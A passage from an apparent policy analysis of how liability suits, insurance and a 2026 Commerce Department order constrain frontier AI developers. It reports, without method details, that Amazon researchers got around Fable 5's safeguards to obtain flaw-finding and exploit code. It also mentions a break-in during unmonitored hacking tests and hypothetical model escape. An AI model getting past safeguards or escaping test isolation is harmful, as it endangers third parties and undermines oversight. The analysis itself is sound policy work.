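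The calculation also leaves out harms that a company suffers even if it wins, such as legal fees, lost executive time and the publication of embarrassing emails. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that the threat of a long case can itself influence a company. The suit against ROSS put ROSS out of business even though it never had to pay a final judgment. The same legal bill would be a minor expense for a company the size of OpenAI.

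### Proving that the model caused the harm

A plaintiff normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that the defendant could have foreseen it. OpenAI disputes both in current cases. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, arguing that he had been at risk for years and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In another suit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI answered that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

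In both cases the plaintiffs at least knew which product was involved. But Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank login, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved. They also consider a developer that releases a model without checking how criminals could misuse it. Many experts and companies have warned about misuse, which helps a plaintiff argue that it was foreseeable. However, some courts have protected gun makers from liability for foreseeable misuse of their products and might treat AI developers the same way.

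AI agents can make liability harder to assign because they add steps between the developer and the harm. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates further agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, the user gave a lawful instruction, and the developer can argue that it sold a general tool with many lawful uses. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine how the system pursues goals, what it could predict and which safety features it had, and treat this as evidence about the choices of the people behind it. This would help more with well-documented systems than with those whose records are incomplete.

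Open-weight models make lawsuits harder over time. Recent estimates suggest that they match a closed model four to seven months after its release, and a criminal can then run one privately, leaving no records with any company. The closed developer can also dispute causation by arguing that withholding its own model would have made no difference, because the attacker could have used the free one, though a court might reject this argument.

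State governments can avoid part of the problem because many consumer-protection laws let an attorney general win by showing that a company misled the public, without tracing a particular injury to a particular answer. The October suits are therefore probably a more reliable threat than most individual claims, though mainly to developers that make false statements about safety. A developer that made no promises about safety would be harder to hold liable this way.

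### Limited assets and optimistic managers

A company cannot pay more than it has. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $500 million. But a company worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $50 million, a tenth of the expected harm. Raising the possible damage to $50 trillion would not raise the company's expected loss. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay the full damages judgment-proof.

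Ordinary harms raise the opposite worry, that the payment is too small to matter to a rich developer. The $1.5 billion settlement in the Bartz case was about 0.8% of Anthropic's $183 billion valuation in a funding round announced three days before the settlement figure became public.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists further reasons why liability may fail to make a company careful enough. Competition can push the company to take risks for market share, it may expect the government to rescue it, and its managers may pursue short-term profits. The company may also be overconfident, which Trout considers especially likely in a young industry full of venture-backed companies. A founder who puts the chance of a $1 billion accident at one in a thousand, when it is one in ten, will expect liability to cost $1 million instead of $100 million. Trout works for a company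 that insures AI, but the list draws on a broad economic literature.

Overconfidence also affects which companies release the riskiest models. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if liability is the only restraint, the company most likely to release a model is the one that thinks its model is safest, even if it judges risk poorly.

### The case for liability as a second tool

Van der Merwe and colleagues still think tort law, which lets injured people sue, has a useful if secondary role. It already applies to AI developers, without new legislation. A court can judge a new kind of accident on its own facts, while a regulator has to foresee it and write a rule. Judges across many states are harder for an industry to influence than a single agency. Courts also treat breaking a safety rule or ignoring an industry standard as evidence of negligence, which gives companies another reason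 to follow rules that officials rarely check.

Beyond causation and limited assets, they object that harms such as election interference don't easily become claims for injury or damaged property, and that few cases reach a judgment, so judges get few chances to say what reasonable care requires. They add that a company may avoid investigating its own risks for fear that a plaintiff will later use the records. That fear has some basis, since the state suits against OpenAI use the company's own disclosures against it. The three authors suggest that legislatures require companies to investigate and document risks, or count doing so as evidence of care. If they had to choose between liability and regulation for frontier AI, they would choose regulation.

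The suits so far support that ranking. They have worked best against product features with identifiable victims, such as how a chatbot talks to teenagers. Nobody has yet shown that a frontier developer delayed a model for fear of paying damages if others misused it.

The most serious objection to relying on liability is that it can't make up for a catastrophe. If an AI-assisted attack killed thousands of people, no payment would bring them back, and a large enough disaster might leave no working court or solvent company. Defenders can reply that liability is meant to prevent harm by making it expensive in advance. That is a fair answer for accidents a company could survive, but not for the largest ones, because the company's expected loss stops growing once the damages exceed what it can pay.

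The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed getting around this by charging extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. In the example above, $450 million of expected harm falls outside what the company could ever pay. If the same carelessness also has a 1% chance of causing a survivable accident, punitive damages of $45 billion for that accident would cover the missing $450 million in expectation. But the US Supreme Court has said punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and $45 billion would be 45 times the compensation for an accident that did $1 billion in harm. Legislatures would probably have to act, and the courts would have to accept it.

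On November 12, 2026, a group of organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco, asking for an injunction but no damages. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the companies have no realistic plan to prevent continued harm from systems they do not fully understand. The plaintiffs rely heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

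An injunction would restrict the companies before harm occurs instead of making them pay afterwards, and a court could issue a temporary one in the time between two model releases. But this California law requires private plaintiffs to show first that they lost money or property. The judge would then have to write an order precise enough to enforce, on a question that experts disagree about. The order would also bind only the five companies, so foreign developers could still publish their model weights.

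### Proposals to widen liability

The largest change is coming in Europe, where a revised EU directive on product liability treats software, including AI, as a product. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, and the company then has to show otherwise. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

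A narrower California law, in effect since January 1, 2026, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it, so the law would not have stopped OpenAI from making its main arguments in the Raine and Florida State cases.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes a discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Hugging Face break-in comes close to fitting that description. As of early December the draft had one Republican backer and had not become law. A rule of this kind could influence developers before it took effect, because they can already see which tests would expose them to liability. It would do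 less about criminals who misuse a model that is working as its developer intended.

Some proposals elsewhere would narrow liability, for instance by protecting developers that follow approved safety rules. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that this protection would remove the reason to do more than the rules require. With a new model every two months, the rules could be several models out of date before anyone revised them, and developers that followed them would still be protected from lawsuits.

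## Insurance and the yearly renewal cycle

An insurer can charge a developer more for the risk of a lawsuit years before any court rules on it. This helps with one weakness of liability, since a manager who expects to leave before the judgment still has to pay this year's premium. But a business insurance policy usually lasts twelve months, and OpenAI and Anthropic each release about six major models in that time. Insurers have also responded to AI largely by excluding it from policies, which leaves companies without cover but does not require them to change what they do.

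### How an insurer changes what a policyholder does

Trout lists several ways for an insurer to make a policyholder more careful. The insurer can base the premium on the policyholder's precautions, so that a developer with better-isolated test machines pays less. It can leave the developer to pay the first part of any loss. It can make cover conditional on certain practices, check that the developer follows them, and refuse a claim if the developer didn't. It can also decline to insure the developer. Some insurers also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws.

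Insurers use most of these tools at renewal, because a policy fixes the price and terms until it ends. American states generally let an insurer cancel a policy early only for a few reasons, such as unpaid premiums or false statements in the application. An insurer that reads about an alarming incident in March may have to wait until a December renewal to raise the price.

An insurer waits an average of six months for a yearly renewal, as a customer does with an annual contract. A developer makes about three releases in that time. Suppose an insurer had covered OpenAI under a policy that renewed every January 1. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026, so the insurer would have waited 164 days to change the terms. If it then gave OpenAI 60 days to meet a new condition, the change would have come more than seven months after the disclosure. OpenAI would have released three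 or four more models by then, and open-weight models usually catch up in four to seven months.

A condition already in the policy works much faster. If a policy covers hacking tests only when monitoring software is running, the developer has a reason to check that it is running before every test. OpenAI had such software but did not run it on the tests that led to the break-in. However, the insurer has to think of the condition in advance, and it may not learn that the developer violated the condition until it receives a claim.

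Short release intervals also make the risk hard to price. At renewal, an insurer can examine only the models that exist then. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR found, the best models will handle tasks about ten times as long by the end of a one-year policy. Past claims are a poor guide too, because they concern models that the developer has mostly replaced. An insurer can solve part of this problem by assessing practices that outlast a model, such as how a company isolates its tests and who has the authority to stop a launch.

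### The standard exclusions

For years, ordinary business policies covered losses involving AI because they didn't exclude them. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The name comes from "silent cyber", the hacking losses that insurers found they were covering about twenty years ago under policies they had never priced for them.

In January 2026, a little over three years after ChatGPT's launch, the Insurance Services Office (ISO) introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. ISO drafts the standard wording that most American insurers use for general liability policies, which cover a business when it injures someone or damages their property. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes the three exclusions.

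| Form | Harm it excludes when generative AI is involved |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and finished work |

The first form is very broad. It excludes any injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses. Lyons expects disputes over what the exclusion covers. If an engineer designs a ladder with a chatbot's help and the ladder breaks, the insurer and the manufacturer could reasonably disagree about whether a resulting injury arose out of AI. Trout notes that courts tend to resolve ambiguous insurance contracts in the policyholder's favor, but a company may have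 to sue its insurer to get that result.

Nobody yet knows how many policies contain the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler in July that more insurers were asking state regulators to approve the forms. She thought most were likely to adopt them soon after, but that the extent of adoption would not be clear until renewals started to come in. In December, Lyons still described insurers as starting to address AI explicitly.

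Yearly renewals delay the exclusion even after an insurer decides to use it. If an insurer began using it in July 2026, the last of its yearly policies to renew would not include it until July 2027, eighteen months after ISO introduced it. A developer would release about nine models in those eighteen months. General liability policies usually cover injuries that happen while the policy is in force, even if the victim sues after it ends, so a new exclusion does not remove cover for earlier injuries.

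### What developers can insure

AI developers buy several kinds of cover, and the ISO forms apply only to general liability. According to Trout, general liability policies cover cases such as an AI agent built into a physical product injuring someone. Technology errors and omissions insurance can cover losses when a carelessly built agent gives wrong information, writes faulty code or makes a payment it shouldn't. Some cyber policies might cover a developer whose agent created a security hole, though this is unusual. When Trout wrote in 2025, insurance brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen by then.

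Insurance covers catastrophes less fully. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit the payment for any single mistake. If a data breach leads to fifty lawsuits, a policy with a $5 million limit per claim pays at most $5 million in total.

OpenAI obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with help from the insurance broker Aon, according to people quoted in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. Another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Aon's head of cyber risk, Kevin Kalinich, said insurers "don't yet have enough capacity" for companies that provide models. He said insurers cannot afford a mistake that causes many losses at once.

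Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and more than twenty in fewer than one year in 500, so it can operate safely with perhaps $20 million available. Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, and a single flaw in it would hit them all. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but it comes from a 1% chance of losing $1 billion, so the insurer needs fifty times as much money available.

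Anthropic filed the prospectus for its planned share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. In it, the company warns investors that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic also discloses that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*.

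Companies selling shares have a legal incentive to mention every plausible risk, so these warnings don't show that an insurer has refused Anthropic any particular coverage. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports more concrete evidence from the prospectus, which discloses that insurance did not fully pay for the $1.5 billion Bartz settlement and that the cost of insuring directors and officers is rising. The rising cost may have little to do with AI safety, because executives of a company about to list its shares can expect more shareholder lawsuits.

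### What companies that use AI can insure

A business that uses someone else's model needs different cover. It might want insurance against losses from a chatbot that misquotes a price or hiring software that rejects people unlawfully. These losses are smaller and more frequent than catastrophes, which makes them easier to insure.

Some insurers have begun to sell policies for AI risks. The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover for AI that performs worse than promised since 2018, and in 2025 the startup Armilla introduced a similar policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. An insurer can test how often a model gets answers right and pay out if the rate falls. But if the supplier replaces the model two months later, the insurer has to test again or rely on results for a model the customer no longer uses. Trout found very few policies that explicitly covered AI risks, though he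 thought this was beginning to change.

The exclusions matter most to these customers, because a small manufacturer can't absorb a large injury claim as easily as an AI developer can. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), written for the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurers are holding back the use of AI and proposes four government measures to build a market in which insurance speeds up adoption.

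If Allen is right, insurers are already putting pressure on developers by leading customers to buy less. But the ISO exclusions apply to all generative AI, so a customer loses the same cover however careful the developer is, and no developer can win those customers back by making its own model safer. Allen's measures could help safety as well as sales if the new policies cost less for safer models, but cheap cover on the same terms for every model would only increase adoption.

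Customers without cover can also ask the developer for an indemnity, which is a promise to pay their losses. Sellers reports that Anthropic has disclosed indemnities with no upper limit. Insurance exclusions give customers a reason to demand more indemnities. Each one moves risk to the developer, which controls the model and is best placed to reduce that risk. It also increases what the developer could owe without increasing its insurance.

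If insurers exclude AI losses, customers could favor large developers of closed models, because an indemnity is worth more from a rich company, and open-weight models that customers download and run themselves come without one. That would help somewhat with risks that a developer can reduce by withdrawing a model, but customers might care less about a model's safety if the developer would pay for their losses.

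### Whether an exclusion disciplines a developer

In theory, an exclusion should make a developer more careful. People take fewer precautions against losses that an insurer will pay for, which economists call moral hazard, and an exclusion puts more of the developer's own money at stake. But the insurer also no longer has a reason to inspect the developer or to lower its premium for a new safeguard. Whether the developer's conduct improves depends on how much it was relying on the insurer's money and how much it was learning from the insurer's checks.

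For the largest developers, the amount of insurance cover at stake is too small to matter much. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Losing $300 million of cover, the most that anyone has reported for OpenAI, would add at most a loss of less than a quarter of one percent of that sum. Anthropic has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing, so much of the cash may already have a purpose, but $300 million is small compared with either figure.

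Premiums are smaller still. In a rough estimate for American property and liability insurance as a whole, Trout assumes that insurers charge 2% to 3% of the amount covered each year. At 2.5%, $300 million of cover would cost $7.5 million a year. Anthropic reported revenue of about $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes, so it took in $7.5 million roughly every two hours. Even if insurers charged AI developers ten times that rate, the premium would be less than a day's revenue. No discount on such a premium would persuade the company to delay an important model by a week.

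Losing a whole policy would be more serious for a developer than losing part of its cover. Trout describes general liability and cyber policies as practically a prerequisite for selling to large companies, so a developer that nobody would insure could lose customers quickly. A developer whose insurer only adds an exclusion avoids this, because it still has a policy to show customers. They would have to read the attached forms to discover that the policy no longer covers the risk they care about.

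Developers cite pressures other than insurance when they explain why they delay models. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible hacking ability. In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it may delay, restrict or abandon a release if evaluations or monitoring show a need for more testing. Neither company mentions an insurer in these explanations. Insurers could still have influenced the companies in private, since policy terms are usually confidential, but with so little money involved, their demands seem unlikely to have been decisive.

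For a large frontier developer, an exclusion probably removes some cover and changes little else. A small AI company is more likely to respond, because a single uninsured claim could bankrupt it. It might avoid risky uses, as an insurer would want, or it might take the risk anyway because it can lose no more than its existing assets.

### When insurance reduces harm

Trout asks when buying insurance leads a company to cause less harm than it would if it faced lawsuits uninsured. Insurance always creates some moral hazard. It can reduce harm overall only if the insurer's efforts more than make up for this, which is possible only if the company was not careful enough to begin with.

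As an invented example, suppose a company has a 3% chance each year of causing a $500 million accident. A safeguard that costs $3 million a year would cut the chance to 1%, reducing the expected yearly loss by $10 million. The table shows what different companies expect to save by buying the safeguard.

| Company | Saving it expects | Does it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, judges the risk correctly | $10 million | Yes |
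| Uninsured, thinks the risk is a tenth as large | $1 million | No |
| Fully insured, at a fixed premium | $0 | No |
| Fully insured, at a premium that falls with the risk | $10 million | Yes |

The insurer cannot improve on the careful company's decision in the first row, but it can help the overconfident company in the second, because the discount saves that company $10 million whatever its founder believes about the risk. This also depends on the insurer knowing the risk better than the founder does. If the insurer also thought the risk was a tenth as large, it would offer a discount of only $1 million, and the company would still skip the safeguard.

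Besides competition and overconfidence, Trout gives two reasons to expect frontier developers to take too little care. Safety research is expensive at the start, and rivals can copy the results without paying, so each company does too little. A serious accident at one company would also damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power's, but the company that took the risk would bear only part of that harm. An insurer that covers the whole industry gains from any research that reduces claims, whichever company uses it. American car insurers, for example, fund an institute that develops safer technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes.

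Trout had expected limited assets to be the main problem and was surprised to conclude that they were not. He tested this by asking which companies could pay a sudden bill of $20 billion, which is about the most insurance any company can buy commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but many startups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed new money from investors. He then asked whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times, and guessed that they would not. Anthropic now holds more than six times that amount and still releases a model about every two months. This fits his guess, though many other things have changed since 2025.

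The argument is strongest for rare, severe accidents that hurt outsiders, such as a model escaping during a test and committing major crimes online. It is weaker for smaller product faults, because customers already punish developers for many of them. Insurance also doesn't help much with deliberate attacks, since nobody can insure a crime they intend to commit. Private insurers cannot cover human extinction, but Trout has suggested elsewhere that the government could charge developers a premium for uninsurable risks and spend the money on safety.

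### Lessons from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest comparison, though people who disagree about AI interpret its history differently. According to Semafor, insurers in the 2010s struggled to price hacking risks with little past data, and lost heavily. They adapted by raising premiums, narrowing coverage and using better risk models. After ransomware attacks became much more common around 2020, many also got companies to change their security practices by refusing to renew cover for those that let staff log in remotely with only a password.

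Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, a 2025 paper that Trout cites as a challenge to his approach. Some of their earlier research, with Daniel Woods, shows how insurance can make a company's response to an incident worse. Cyber insurers often send a policyholder to a lawyer after a breach, who hires the technical investigators. To keep the findings out of a later lawsuit, lawyers often discourage the investigators from writing down what went wrong or recommending improvements. The company and its insurer may then learn less from the breach.

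Liability policies commonly forbid a policyholder to admit fault without the insurer's consent, which could do more harm at a frontier developer than at other companies. Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led it to look. An insurer facing a large claim might well have asked OpenAI to say less or to wait, and other developers could have gone on running faulty tests in the meantime. An insurer that covered several developers would have a reason to favor disclosure, because a warning to the others could save it from paying more claims.

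Trout acknowledges other failures that critics have documented, including insurers that underpriced risks to win business and others that helped policyholders avoid liability with box-ticking exercises. Insurers also knew what to ask for with remote logins, because security experts already agreed that a second check, such as a code sent to a phone, was worthwhile, and it works much the same way whatever software a company runs. Frontier AI has few measures as well tested. Monitoring and isolating hacking tests may be the best candidates for insurers to require, since the incidents of 2026 showed what can happen without them.

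### A narrow mandate

Trout doesn't expect the insurance market to solve these problems without help. An overconfident company sees little reason to buy cover for catastrophes, and insurers would rather exclude them. He therefore proposes that the law require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies leave out. He thinks a broad mandate covering routine risks would be worse.

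A single specialized insurer would provide the cover, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. With no competitors, it would not have to lower its standards to win customers. Members of a mutual also pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to want the others inspected. American nuclear operators already insure their plants through a mutual. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that a company owns and uses only to insure itself, because no outsider would then have money at stake.

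Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could benefit from such a law. He says the company did not fund the research, which the Centre for the Governance of AI and another nonprofit program supported. His conclusion about limited assets also goes against his earlier work, so he seems to have been willing to change his mind. Still, he does not compare insurance with direct regulation in any depth, and someone without his job might have given regulation more weight.

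A mutual with so few members would have difficulty paying claims. Suppose five developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing $20 billion in harm. Premiums equal to the expected loss would total $1 billion a year, or $200 million per developer, so it would take twenty years to collect enough to pay for one accident. The mutual would need backing from other insurers or the right to bill its members after an accident. US law requires nuclear operators to contribute in this way.

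For Anthropic, $200 million is a little over two days' revenue, so it could easily pay even a fairly priced premium for catastrophes. A mandate would constrain developers mostly because an insurer could stop a launch by refusing the cover they legally needed to operate. The insurer would then act much like a licensing agency, and the public would have good reason to ask who had chosen its inspectors, especially if the developers owned the insurer.

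A mandate could also remove the wait of up to a year for new insurance terms by requiring developers to get their insurer's approval before releasing each major model. But a legislature would first have to pass the mandate, and the law would have little power over foreign developers of open-weight models.

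## Government orders to withdraw or delay a model

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department got two of Anthropic's models off the market within hours of sending a letter, three days after their release. Officials used an existing power, so they did not have to wait for a new statute or a judge. An insurer, by comparison, may have to wait months for a renewal before it can change a developer's terms. But the officials acted before anyone outside the government could examine their evidence, and the same power does little about a model that people have already downloaded.

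### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners who use it to defend software.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Former White House AI chief David Sacks said officials then asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and that the company refused, according to law professor Rozenshtein's *A Kill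 Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, until further notice, to get a license before sending two of its models abroad or providing them to any foreign person anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening.

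| Date (2026) | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models | 0 |
| June 12 | The order arrives, and Anthropic withdraws both models | 3 |
| June 26 | Commerce lets approved US organizations use Mythos 5 again | 17 |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls | 21 |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access | 22 |

The government did not know of the weakness for most of the three days before the order. The think tank CEPA puts the time from Amazon's complaint to the shutdown at less than 24 hours.

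The delay after the order was much longer. The controls stayed in place for 18 days while Anthropic worked to improve its safeguards and persuade Commerce that they were good enough. Customers therefore got a repaired product 22 days after the release, well within the two months between Anthropic's major models. Anthropic's timeline does not include the date the repair was finished, so it is hard to tell how much of the 18 days went to engineering and how much to negotiation.

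### How export law reached a model already on sale

Export controls usually concern things that cross a border, such as machine tools or chips, but they also cover technology, including information needed to make or use a controlled item. Giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For example, giving it to a French engineer on a work visa in California counts as an export to France. The rule does not apply when the recipient is a US citizen or lawful permanent resident.

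Commerce normally publishes a list of the items that need a license. In urgent cases it can instead send one company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed this letter and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) reports that the State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications but do not have to approve these letters. With so few people to consult, Lutnick could act within a day.

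Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows the government to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows it to require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

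Neither provision clearly covers what Anthropic was doing. Fable 5's users send it questions and get answers, but never receive the model. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. The military-intelligence provision also concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country, including close allies. Some House members wrote to Commerce on June 18 that this looked like "a significant new application" of its powers (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

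The government could reply that access gives away some of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on large numbers of Fable's answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the deemed-export rule does not apply to the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

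Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was at least plausible. Some of Fable's answers might count as controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to build tools for a cyberattack. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not catch the dangerous answers. On this theory, the legal question depends on the same disputed fact as the safety question.

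Anthropic could not comply by blocking only foreigners, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States, including some Anthropic employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that many requests come from other companies' software. Anthropic would therefore have had to know the nationality of its customers' staff too.

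Officials may well have wanted the model withdrawn from everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that they knew Anthropic had no other way to comply. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that the order singled out foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. The earlier request to pull Fable 5 is consistent with both accounts.

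Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Courts will often struggle to review such a short-lived order before it ends, and until they do, officials can use the same legal theory against another model.

### What Anthropic changed and promised

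Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and Fable 5 then passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often, which helps explain why users complained when Fable 5 returned. Anthropic did not report retraining Fable 5 itself, so the order seems to have produced the same kind of quick fix that unhappy customers can get.

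According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own testing center, CAISI, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the government, because the old safeguards were in place when Lutnick sent the letter. But this is Anthropic's account of the testers' view, and safeguards that are strong overall can still have a serious gap.

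Anthropic also made four promises:

1. It will give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards and technical staff to help test them.
2. It will tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards and share the repairs for testing.
3. It will provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint research.
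4. It will work with the government and other developers toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Some of this extends work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for almost two years, so the order may only have sped it up. The promises include no deadlines or amounts of computing power, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company has kept them.

A more useful result may be a scale for judging how serious a bypass is, which Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily other people could find it. In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed mainly about how much Amazon's finding mattered, and had no common standard for settling it. If they had already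 agreed that a certain score meant withdrawal, officials could have acted just as quickly with less room for favoritism. But the first criterion favors Anthropic's side of the June dispute, so officials should try the scale on other cases before relying on it.

### Whether the evidence justified the speed

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The same day, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor and already known, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. After more testing, Anthropic reported that every model it tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

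Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but some outsiders agreed. A security researcher who had seen the findings said Amazon's team was "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI", according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* describes an open letter, signed by a group of cybersecurity leaders, that asked the administration to reverse the order.

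The government has said less about its evidence. Sacks claimed the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable. Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the body that does such evaluations. S&P Global's account of the hearing includes no findings from that evaluation.

One official gave Axios a different reason, which Transformer repeats: the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks. That is a better argument than the bypass, because a short delay could help defenders even if Amazon's particular finding was harmless. It would also explain why Commerce let approved organizations use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, four days before it released Fable 5 to the public. But according to CEPA, the US and UK governments had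 both reviewed Fable 5 before launch, so officials could have asked for the extra weeks then.

The best general defense of the order is that officials sometimes have to act before they are sure. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes this as stopping the export first and judging the technical merits later. In an invented example, withdrawing a model for three weeks costs $200 million, and a serious attack using a bypass would cost $5 billion. Withdrawal is then worthwhile if leaving the model available would raise the chance of such an attack by more than 4 percentage points, so officials can reasonably act on a suspicion that would not convince a court.

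Officials do need to estimate how much a model increases risk. If an attacker can get the same help from another public model, withdrawing Fable 5 prevents almost no harm, however dangerous the technique sounds. A tester can check this quickly by giving the same requests to other models. Anthropic reported its first comparison on the night of the order. The government could probably have made a similar one before sending the letter and still acted that weekend, so the evidence looks too weak for a decision of this size.

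### Voluntary review before release

Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump told agencies to set up a voluntary process for giving the government early access to models. His June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs them to develop a classified test of how well models can hack, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which are "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Agencies had 60 days to design the process, so it did not yet exist when Anthropic released Fable 5.

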